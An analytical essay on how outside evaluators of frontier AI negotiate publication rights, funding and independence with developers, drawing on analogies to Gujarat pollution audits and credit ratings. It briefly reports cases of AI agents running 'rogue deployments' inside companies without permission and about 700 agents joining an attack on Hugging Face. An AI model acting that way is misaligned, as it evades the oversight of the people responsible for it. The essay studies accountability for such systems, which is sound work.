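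Official meetings may not replace informal ones, since employees may be more guarded when they know the company arranged the conversation. Clear rules about what staff can share would help somewhat. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR's embedded researchers except in listed categories, such as model architectures. These exceptions keep some important facts from METR, but employees know which questions they can answer without risking their jobs. Korbak wants every company to adopt clear rules for how its staff can deal with auditors.

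## Control over what evaluators publish

The public usually learns less than the evaluator does, because the developer has some control over the report. The developer may have the right to approve the whole text, to redact particular information, or to withdraw from the exercise and have its information excluded. METR often states in its reports which of these rights a developer had, so the reports are a good record of how the terms have changed since 2023.

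### From confidential pilots to reviewed reports

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude when it was still ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. METR later wrote that nobody should consider this work an audit of either model. The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release.

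OpenAI itself told the public about the GPT-4 tests in its system card, which disclosed that the testers had not had the final version and could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for particular tasks. The disclosure was candid, but OpenAI could have withheld it. METR said it wanted to clear up confusion about its role. That confusion could have done harm, because someone who believed that METR was auditing the leading companies might have taken its silence as a good sign, when METR had no right to speak regardless of what it found.

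By August 2025 METR could publish its own report on GPT-5, subject to OpenAI's review and approval. Its October 2025 post on the gpt-oss experiments went through a similar process. METR says it changed no conclusions in either case but made one material edit to the gpt-oss post at OpenAI's request. METR had recommended that OpenAI set clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" in dangerous capability. In describing OpenAI's response, METR originally mentioned differences between the published paper on the experiments and an earlier draft. It removed that passage because OpenAI considered the contents of drafts confidential.

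The version OpenAI approved still criticized the company for claiming to have internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks without sharing them or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI had removed some evidence on this point but left the criticism in place. That is encouraging, but approved reports are a poor guide to how a developer uses a veto, because outsiders never see the reports it blocks. An evaluator that expects a review may also omit from its first draft anything it thinks the developer would remove.

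Anthropic gave METR a different role in its reports on sabotage risk, which the company wrote and redacted itself before showing METR the hidden text. METR read both versions of the first report and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). For the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). These reviews gave readers an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic had good reasons to withhold the text.

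In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's report on automated research. Among other objections, METR thought a survey about the use of the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions. Anthropic went on working with METR, which tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. This differs from the simple model of an auditor with n clients, which assumes that a client leaves after a damaging report.

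### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, went further than any of these arrangements. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March, and assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

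METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Each company received a draft a week before publication and could object to how METR presented a fact, but it had no right to approve the text. METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit certain reports for approval.

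The companies had much stronger rights earlier in the process. Until a company approved the use of any of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Nothing indicates that any company did so, but readers can't rule it out. Suppose six companies had started, three of them had the same serious weakness, and two of those three had left. The report would have shown the weakness at one of four companies, even though three of the original six had it.

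Letting a company withdraw from an evaluation without public disclosure gives it more leverage in disputes over redactions, because it can threaten to leave without risking its reputation. An evaluator might still offer this option because companies would otherwise refuse to take part.

Suppose that taking part earns a company goodwill worth 4, and that its results are equally likely to be mild, doing damage of 2, or bad, doing damage of 12. If the company can leave silently, it gains 2 when the results are mild and leaves with 0 when they are bad. Its average gain is 1, so it joins. Now suppose that METR would announce a departure, which would do the company damage of 6. The company still gains 2 from mild results, but with bad ones it loses 8 if it stays and 6 if it leaves. On average it loses 2, so it doesn't join. With these numbers, METR gets access only if the company can leave silently,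 but then the public sees a report only when the results are mild. METR would learn about the bad results too, but couldn't publish them.

Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR marked a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it describes as a subjective judgement. It states at the start of the report that, except where noted, the redacted information was not important to those conclusions. But METR also says that a number of interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without any note. The opening statement can therefore be true even if the report has lost much of its supporting detail. This matters little to readers who already trust METR, but it leaves sceptics with less evidence for judging its conclusions.

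METR also held some things back itself, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. A careful editor would cut such claims about anyone, but the practice favored the companies if METR kept flattering claims that were equally weak. METR's admission covers only the unflattering ones.

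It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. Such comparisons would have been valuable because no developer could make them alone, but a ranking might have persuaded the company that expected to come last to use its option to withdraw silently.

METR's employees can't easily fill gaps in its publications through conversation. Under its confidentiality policy, they should not comment on developers based on non-public information. Outside official communications, they should also avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to having a certain ability. The policy is sensible, since even a denial can reveal a secret, but it means that the public learns what METR sees inside companies almost entirely through official publications, on terms METR has had to negotiate.

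METR stands by its conclusions and thinks the pilot was an excellent step forward. It also says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

### Editing the Hugging Face report

At the outset of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed that METR and Redwood could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, which included most of the investigators' evidence because they worked mainly from OpenAI's internal records.

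The private report that METR gave OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures about the data and part of the name that one agent had given itself. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe what each redaction removed. METR and Redwood state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

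OpenAI also commented on the rest of the text. In response, METR and Redwood made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Their statement about redactions does not cover these edits, which can matter even when the facts stay the same, because a finding on the first page alarms more people than the same finding on the thirtieth. The published version is not gentle, since it opens with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and about 700 that joined the attack, but outsiders cannot compare it with the draft. An evaluator could let readers judge such edits by publishing the developer's comments, with any secrets removed.

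METR knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it still stands by its substantive claims. A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would remove much of this pressure. Better publication terms would not, because OpenAI could still choose not to invite anyone next time.

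### The talks of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He committed Anthropic to this at once, named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*, he also pledged that Anthropic would not be able to redact conclusions merely because they were unfavourable.

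Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". The same month, the evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Reuters summarises the letter's demands as independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The White House accord followed at the end of September, but did not specify how outside reviews should work.

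Both companies had now endorsed editorial freedom in general terms, but the details still had to go into contracts. According to Reuters' sources, both were still seeking strict control on 5 October.

The companies were concerned about trade secrets, because an embedded evaluator sees far more than someone who tests a finished model, and might later work inside a rival. According to one of Reuters' sources, the parties discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both companies may also sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, which gives them a strong reason to protect those secrets, but also a reason to want an outside evaluation that investors will believe.

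It is hard to protect commercial secrets without hiding some of the evidence about risk. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as commercial secrets. The same details help outsiders estimate how quickly its models are improving. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. One contract already in use, which Reuters saw, bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies impose similar terms on many of the firms they work with, but few of those firms are meant to inform the public about the company.

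Neither company fully accepted Reuters' description, but their replies don't quite contradict it. Anthropic objected that the description did not fit all of its discussions, so it may have fit some. OpenAI denied wanting approval of a whole report but said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and a company can control much of a report through redactions. Evaluators may disclose whether OpenAI made major redactions.

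Anthropic's talks had reportedly advanced by 8 October, and it announced the terms on 15 October, according to Reuters. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could not veto what METR said about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It could require redactions only in narrow categories, which the two sides had agreed in advance, according to Clubic. If METR thought a redaction was excessive, it could say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

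Anthropic was developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR was in the third, and other evaluators would get less. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Anthropic placed SecureBio in the first tier to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report, and said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio's own rules forbid redactions that conceal poor performance. If Anthropic asked for such a redaction, SecureBio could refuse, but it would then have no approved report to publish.

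Anthropic addressed the fear of leaks mainly by limiting who can see the embedded team's work. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to it. This limit constrains METR less than a ban on working for rivals, which would have left it dependent on a single developer and unable to compare companies.

OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the scope of each. METR's two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centre on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. METR probably could not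 have signed if either company had barred the whole organisation from working with the other.

ITPro gives no terms for approval or redaction. But the conditions for Apollo that thezvi quoted bar OpenAI from removing information simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is similar to the pledge in Amodei's essay two months earlier. OpenAI may have matched a rival's public promise, or the evaluators may have asked both companies for the same condition.

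All these terms remain voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. A law could set minimum publication rights for every evaluator, including those that now need a developer's approval to publish.

### What moved the terms

| Engagement | Developer's control over the report | What the evaluator could tell readers |
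|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude pilots, 2023 | Complete, through confidentiality agreements | Nothing, unless the company agreed |
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI reviewed and approved the text | That a review took place and, for gpt-oss, that it led to one material edit |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No approval; each company could redact its own non-public information or leave silently | Which redactions METR considered highly relevant |
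| Hugging Face report, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information and comment on the rest | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important |
| Anthropic's first tier, October 2026 | Anthropic approves the report | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers, October 2026 | Redactions only | That it disagrees with a redaction |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information | That OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee had said |

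Developers began to loosen their terms on publication before the incidents of summer 2026. The pilot behind the Frontier Risk Report started in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't explain why four companies gave up the right to approve that report. It does help explain the offer of embedded evaluators, since Amodei named it as one of two things that convinced him to call for slower development. Yet almost three months after the attack, the companies were reportedly still asking for strict control over what evaluators published.

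If the sources are right, the demands of 5 October were a step back from the spring pilot, in which both companies had taken part. Deeper access is one likely reason, because an embedded team learns more secrets it could reveal. But access does not seem to be the main influence on publication terms, since in Anthropic's tiers the evaluators with the most access have the most freedom to publish.

Publicity may have influenced Anthropic's change of position. Reuters said on 15 October that it had published its first story about the talks earlier that week. According to Reuters' source, Anthropic's position had already changed by then, so readers' reactions to the story can't have caused the change. Reporters' questions before publication could have caused it, as could the prospect of someone comparing the contracts with Amodei's essay. The story may have hurried Anthropic's announcement, but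 it is very unlikely to have produced the arrangement itself, which by then included office space and equipment for six people.

OpenAI had its own reasons to show progress. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers, the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. If that was true, the dismissals did not start the negotiations, though they may have made OpenAI keener to finish them. In its November announcement, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro, which reported the agreements in the same week that California sued the company, concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. The lawsuit cannot explain the contracts, because OpenAI was already finalising them in October.

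The evaluators' public letter came before the reported shift, so it could have contributed. But a coalition in Emerson's sense would have refused any contract that fell short of its conditions. The letter called for independent control of findings, yet SecureBio took on a review that it could publish only with Anthropic's approval. On 14 October, a day before Anthropic's announcement and six days after talks had reportedly moved on, METR published a proposal for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. The proposal may repeat points that METR had already made in private, but its publication can't have caused the earlier change. The letter probably made it easier for each evaluator to ask for editorial control, since a company could no longer treat the request as peculiar to one organisation.

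Trust from earlier work is a better explanation for the differences between evaluators than for the timing. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five from between October 2025 and September 2026 on Anthropic's models, reports or monitoring. Anthropic said that it gives more freedom to evaluators it has worked with before, and METR got the best terms. But METR's record did not change between 5 and 8 October. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and still needed approval for its next review. One review may not have been enough to earn Anthropic's trust, or Anthropic may have wanted closer control over a subject in which a careless detail could help someone build a weapon.

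Anthropic's position may also have shifted less than the two dates suggest. The account of the change by 8 October comes from one person and concerns Anthropic's talks with "some evaluators". If Anthropic had demanded strict control from new evaluators and made progress with ones it already knew, both reports could be true without its position towards anyone having changed. However, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Even a real concession within three days could be routine. Companies often start with a standard contract that asks for a lot, then give way on the points the other side cares about most. If Anthropic did the same, no outside event is needed to explain the change.

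Being hard to replace could also explain METR's terms. Once Amodei had named METR in his essay, Anthropic would have had to explain its absence. If Anthropic moves other evaluators up a tier, those decisions could help show whether trust or scarcity is behind the terms it grants. Trust would be the better explanation if Anthropic widens SecureBio's rights after a satisfactory review, even though other biosecurity evaluators are available. Scarcity would be the better explanation if a newcomer with rare skills gets the freedom to publish from the start.

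## Who pays evaluators and who chooses them

Donors pay for METR's work, so it did not need Anthropic's money when it negotiated its place inside the company. Anthropic does pay Accenture, the consultancy that became its first embedded evaluator, which raises the objection that a company is paying its own examiner. An evaluator's dependence on a developer can come from who pays it, who selects it, and who can end the engagement.

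One party can pay an evaluator while another chooses it. When METR tests an unreleased model, donors pay, but the developer decides whether to invite METR and can refuse to share its next model. A law could instead make the developer pay for an evaluator that a regulator selects and only the regulator can dismiss. That evaluator would have less to fear from reporting honestly, even though the developer paid it. In the earlier example of an auditor with n clients, the auditor was tempted to withhold a finding only because the client could leave.

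The Illinois law on annual audits lets developers choose their auditor. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, it requires each large developer to "annually retain a third party".

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a second team under the same managers gets 1. A separate organisation paid by the audited company gets 2, the grade they give most outside audits of algorithms. To get 3, an auditor must be appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and have enforceable access rights. METR doesn't fit the scale well, since it has independent funding but no enforceable right of access.

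### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these arrangements comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The court that created the system had foreseen the conflict of interest, so an audit team could take on no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost around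 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
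- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also re-checked a sample of factories audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80% but didn't end them. Its auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

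In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more honestly at the factories that hadn't hired them, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

The factories then polluted less. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28%, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories, and report that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015. The factories had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

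The four changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, or whether paying auditors from a central pool would have helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. Without re-checks, a factory could have paid its auditor on the side. Without random assignment, auditors could still have won clients by being known as lenient. And an assigned auditor on the old fee couldn't have afforded to take the measurements. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy payments improved reporting further, but it doesn't come from the randomized comparison. The experiment also can't separate the effects of paying, selecting and dismissing auditors, because the factories lost all three powers at once.

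Weaker reforms may not be enough. False reporting was common under the old system, even though it required auditors to rotate and threatened to strike off dishonest ones.

Re-checking would be the hardest part to copy for AI. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later with the same instrument, but two honest teams testing the same AI model could publish very different numbers, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. A checker could more easily confirm the routine parts of an evaluation, such as whether the evaluator made as many attempts as it reported and read the transcripts it said it had. Accuracy payments like Gujarat's could cover that work. They differ from the payments for results that SecureBio and OpenAI rule out, because an auditor earned the bonus for matching the re-check, whether or not the reading favored the factory.

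### When borrowers pay for their own ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors use the ratings, but the borrower usually pays for them. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. The economists Jiang, Stanford and Xie reported in 2012 that during the four years when only Moody's depended on borrowers' fees, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. They found that the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged borrowers too.

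Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, securities built from bundles of other debts. The staff who monitored these securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented staff who rated them, and the size of the disagreement predicted later downgrades. In a second study, of 916 such securities, Griffin and Tang found that 91.2% of those with the top AAA rating before April 2007 met only the agency's standard for AA, the grade below.

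The strongest contrary evidence comes from Covitz and Harrison, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, who in 2003 examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and Standard & Poor's. If the agencies had been delaying bad news to please the companies that paid them, bond prices should have fallen well before the downgrades, as investors found it out for themselves. Price movements instead suggested that the agencies cared mainly about their reputations.

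Both findings may be right. An agency that rates ordinary company bonds has thousands of clients, so losing one hardly matters. Collateralised debt obligations came from far fewer banks, each of which brought the agencies one deal after another. DeAngelo's argument about auditors implies that agencies would be more lenient with those banks. The market for evaluating frontier AI looks much more like the market for rating these obligations than the one for rating company bonds, because it has only a handful of developers.

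### How evaluators get their money

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some of them receive funding from companies whose models they help evaluate. The rest of their money comes mainly from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

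Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR refuses it and also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier, undated post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it was open to gifts from such employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

METR is well funded even though it refuses this money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but METR could clearly keep paying its staff after a quarrel with any developer.

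According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its free access and tokens "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". With its new funds, METR could at least buy more of its own tokens for commercially available models. It would then depend on AI companies mainly for access to unreleased models.

Free tokens may also make an evaluation less reliable. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an AI auditor tends to miss the same faults as the system it audits if both come from the same family of models. An evaluator that uses a developer's tokens to have that developer's model read thousands of transcripts could therefore miss the same faults as the model, even if the evaluator's staff are honest.

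Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that Apollo generally asks for the market rate. Apollo rejects payment that depends on the outcome, as well as any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluations. One advantage of a fee over a gift of tokens is that outsiders can more easily judge its size if the evaluator discloses it.

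The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) campaigns for audits and works on audit standards, but does not conduct audits itself. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. The article names no AI developer among the funders, though current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies have donated. Brundage says these donors would love to see more accountability, but some of them may own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited. Another funder, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check, so it would gain from more auditing.

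Organisations that build tests can have similar ties. Epoch AI created a leading mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. Its *Our funding* says that it gets most of its money from grants and donations but also receives funding from large AI companies such as Google.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside the company, testing its safeguards and whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

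Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt Claude. In December 2025 Anthropic announced an expanded partnership that included a dedicated Accenture Anthropic Business Group. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the two companies also planned to jointly develop products for banks and life sciences companies. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention the potential conflict of interest.

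Other lines of business protect an evaluator from pressure only if they don't depend on the same client. Suppose Accenture earned 50 times as much from installing Claude for customers as from testing it. A damaging report could put both incomes at risk even if Anthropic made no threats, because customers who read that Claude's safeguards had failed might cancel their projects. Nobody has shown that Accenture has softened a finding, and a large consultancy has a reputation to protect. But paying Faculty from a neutral fund would protect only the income from testing.

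Financial auditing has dealt with a similar problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. American law now restricts the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits. A rule copied from that law might miss Accenture, because Accenture sells third parties services based on Anthropic's product. A rule for AI evaluators would have to cover income from distributing a developer's models as well as income from the developer.

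### People who have worked together

Evaluators can have personal and workplace ties to developers outside their contracts. METR disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a policy of weighing the skills a project needs against the potential for bias. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths with the people they would be assessing.

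The field is too small to avoid conflicts of interest easily. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that safety evaluators of frontier AI probably had only a few hundred full-time employees in total. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. Developers compete for the same people, and Barnes says the soaring pay they offer has made it harder for METR to recruit. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators' staff may hold shares in a developer they used to work for that they can't yet sell, or may hope for a job at a company they are examining.

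Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. A cooling-off period makes the shortage of qualified people worse at first. If 300 people could do the work and a third had left a developer within the past two years, a two-year ban would leave 200 eligible. Brundage has suggested to Kahn that auditors could build mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. Then only a few members would need the rarest skills, and colleagues with no friends at the developer could question their conclusions.

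### Four remedies

The proposals for making evaluators less dependent on developers differ in which decisions they change about paying and choosing evaluators. Under every arrangement in the table, the developer could still obstruct the work by withholding its models, unless a law or contract gave the evaluator a right to access them.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who selects | Who can end the engagement |
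|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers jointly, through the fund | The fund | The fund |
| Assignment by a third party | Developer or a fund | A regulator or other neutral body, perhaps by lot | The same body |
| Limit on income from one client | Developer, up to the limit | Developer | Developer |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, out of the developer's premiums | Insurer | Insurer, though the developer may change insurers |

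Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators. An evaluator that angered one developer could then still expect work from the fund.

The main objection to a voluntary fund is that evaluators would still depend on the developers as a group, since companies that disliked the fund's choices could stop contributing. Developers would find it harder to stop paying a compulsory levy. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, but the Forum is the developers' trade association. Pooling money among competitors also raises antitrust concerns, which is one reason for the independent administrator. A fund would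 not address the influence of friendships and future jobs, or the shortage of experts, though steady income might help evaluators compete for staff.

Assignment deals most directly with selection and dismissal, because a developer that can't choose its evaluator can't reward leniency with another contract. Gujarat provides good evidence for assignment, but only in combination with the other three changes. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the board was never created.

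The most serious objection to choosing evaluators by lot is the shortage of qualified people. Gujarat's new system had more volunteer auditors than it needed, but a specialised AI test might have only three capable evaluators, two of which have staff with shares or close friends at the developer. Excluding those two would leave only one evaluator and no draw. It may be better to keep all three and disclose the ties, because leniency would still earn an evaluator no extra work. The body in charge would also have to hold a separate draw for each field, so that it didn't assign biologists to hacking tests. Developers could reasonably object to showing their secrets to an organisation they hadn't vetted, but a regulator could check evaluators' security before admitting them to the draw. CNBC reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, which may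 soon give California a starting point.

A limit on the share of income an evaluator can earn from one client would reduce what it loses when a developer dismisses it, while still letting developers choose their evaluators. Accountants' international code of ethics has a version of this limit. If a listed company supplies more than 15% of its auditor's fees for two years in a row, an outside accountant has to review the audit. Under a strict 15% limit, an evaluator that worked for all six signatories of the White House accord could earn at most 90% of its income from them, and one that worked for two could earn at most 30%. Either would have to earn the rest elsewhere.

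Such a limit would be hard on new evaluators, which usually start with one client, and so could make the shortage worse. It also would not cover free access. METR earns nothing from developers, so it would satisfy any limit on income.

AI Frontiers favours compulsory insurance as a remedy, which would make the evaluator answer to an insurer that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an insurer might be a demanding client because lower risks let it charge lower premiums and win customers, and every accident it prevents after selling a policy saves it money. A developer could still look for an insurer that asks few questions, but that insurer would have to pay the claims.

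However, insurers may not be able to do the job. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security. CSIS is writing about businesses that use AI, which are far more numerous than frontier developers. An insurer with six large clients could insist on inspecting each of them, but it would have to hire inspectors from the same few hundred qualified people.

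Insurers have less reason to prevent losses that far exceed the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Raising the limit would increase the insurer's incentive, but only until the claim became too large for any insurer to pay. Trout (2024) therefore prefers a compulsory government programme that would charge developers of the largest models according to their risk and cover the damage itself. The government would then have a financial reason to examine the models closely. Trout accepts that this reason disappears for risks to human existence, since no government could pay for those either.

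## Whether evaluators' findings change what developers do

Favorable terms don't prove that an evaluator has influence. A developer can ignore an evaluator that it neither pays nor chose, and it can follow the advice of one that has almost no rights under its contract.

Some changes a developer might make in response to a finding are much harder than others. Correcting a document takes somebody a few hours, and a developer that only ever makes this kind of change is using its evaluators just to check its writing. Changing a test takes computing power and the time of busy staff, and the new result may be less welcome than the old one. Changing a safeguard alters the product, and customers may find that it refuses more of their requests. A company that delays or cancels a release can lose revenue and its lead over rivals.

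It is often hard to tell whether the evaluator caused a change, because the developer may have found the problem itself or already planned the repair. The best evidence would be a dated record of what the developer intended before it saw the finding and what it decided afterwards, with no other relevant news in between. An acknowledgement from the developer is weaker evidence, since crediting outsiders makes a company look open-minded. A close match between the finding and the change also helps. If a reviewer complains that a report leaves out a particular word and the developer then adds it, coincidence is unlikely.

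### The gpt-oss experiments

In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss, which covered biology and hacking. METR received a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model. It sent back 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count | Highly urgent ones implemented |
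|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more of the model's ability | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI counted nine as adopted. The difference may be the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR considered only partly addressed.

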